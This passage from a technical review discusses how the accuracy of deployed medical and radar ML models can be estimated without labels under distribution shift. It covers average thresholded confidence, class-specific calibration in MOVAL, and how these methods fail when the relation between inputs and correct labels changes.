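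Software for this kind of monitoring often separates checks that need labels from checks that don't. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) has one module that compares data from different periods or hospitals without labels, and another that uses labels to measure how well a model trained on one period predicts outcomes in another. *TRIAGE* recommends tracking confidence scores and input data separately for subgroups between periodic checks on newly labelled patients, because stable averages can hide a decline in one subgroup.

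Regulators may not hear of a shift in input data even when a manufacturer detects it. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* points out that MAUDE, the US database of medical device problems, has no way to report such a shift, because it isn't an "adverse event".

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some researchers try to estimate the error rate from unlabelled data. A common method, average thresholded confidence, starts with a set of labelled validation cases. If the model got 90% of those cases right, the operator finds the confidence that 90% of them exceed, say 0.7. If only 82% of new cases exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

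This works as long as there are as many wrong predictions above 0.7 as correct ones below it, because the two then cancel out. The method counts every silent failure as correct, so if a shift adds more silent failures than correct predictions below 0.7, the estimate is too high.

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) improved such estimates with MOVAL, a tool that fits a separate threshold or temperature for each predicted class (*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*). This helps when some classes are rare, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. In three image classification tasks, separate thresholds lowered the average error of the accuracy estimate from 4.4 to 3.5 percentage points, and adding temperature scaling lowered it to 2.9.

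An average error of 2.9 points is small enough to detect a collapse in accuracy but too large to distinguish a selective risk of 1% from one of 3%. Estimates of sensitivity, which matters more for a rare disease, were still off by 15 points on average. In tests on only the two rarest of ten classes, class-specific fitting reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 27 points to 22, which is still too large to be useful for a decision about safety. Of the 197 shifts in these tasks, 190 were artificial alterations of small photographs, and only seven came from real differences between collections of skin images.

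Error-rate estimates in a radar study were off by a similar amount. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) estimates a detector's error rate by comparing its outputs with the mix of labels in its training data. Most of the estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true rate. An estimate of 6% from such a tool would be compatible with both the 1% and the 12% in the opening example.

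All these methods need some assumption in place of the missing labels. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), they commonly assume that the relation between inputs and correct labels hasn't changed. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), for instance, restricts its method to covariate shift. If the definition of a disease changes, the model's scores stay the same, and so does the estimated accuracy, even if many predictions are now wrong. A radiologist could discover the resulting errors in an afternoon by applying the new definition to 50 cleared films.
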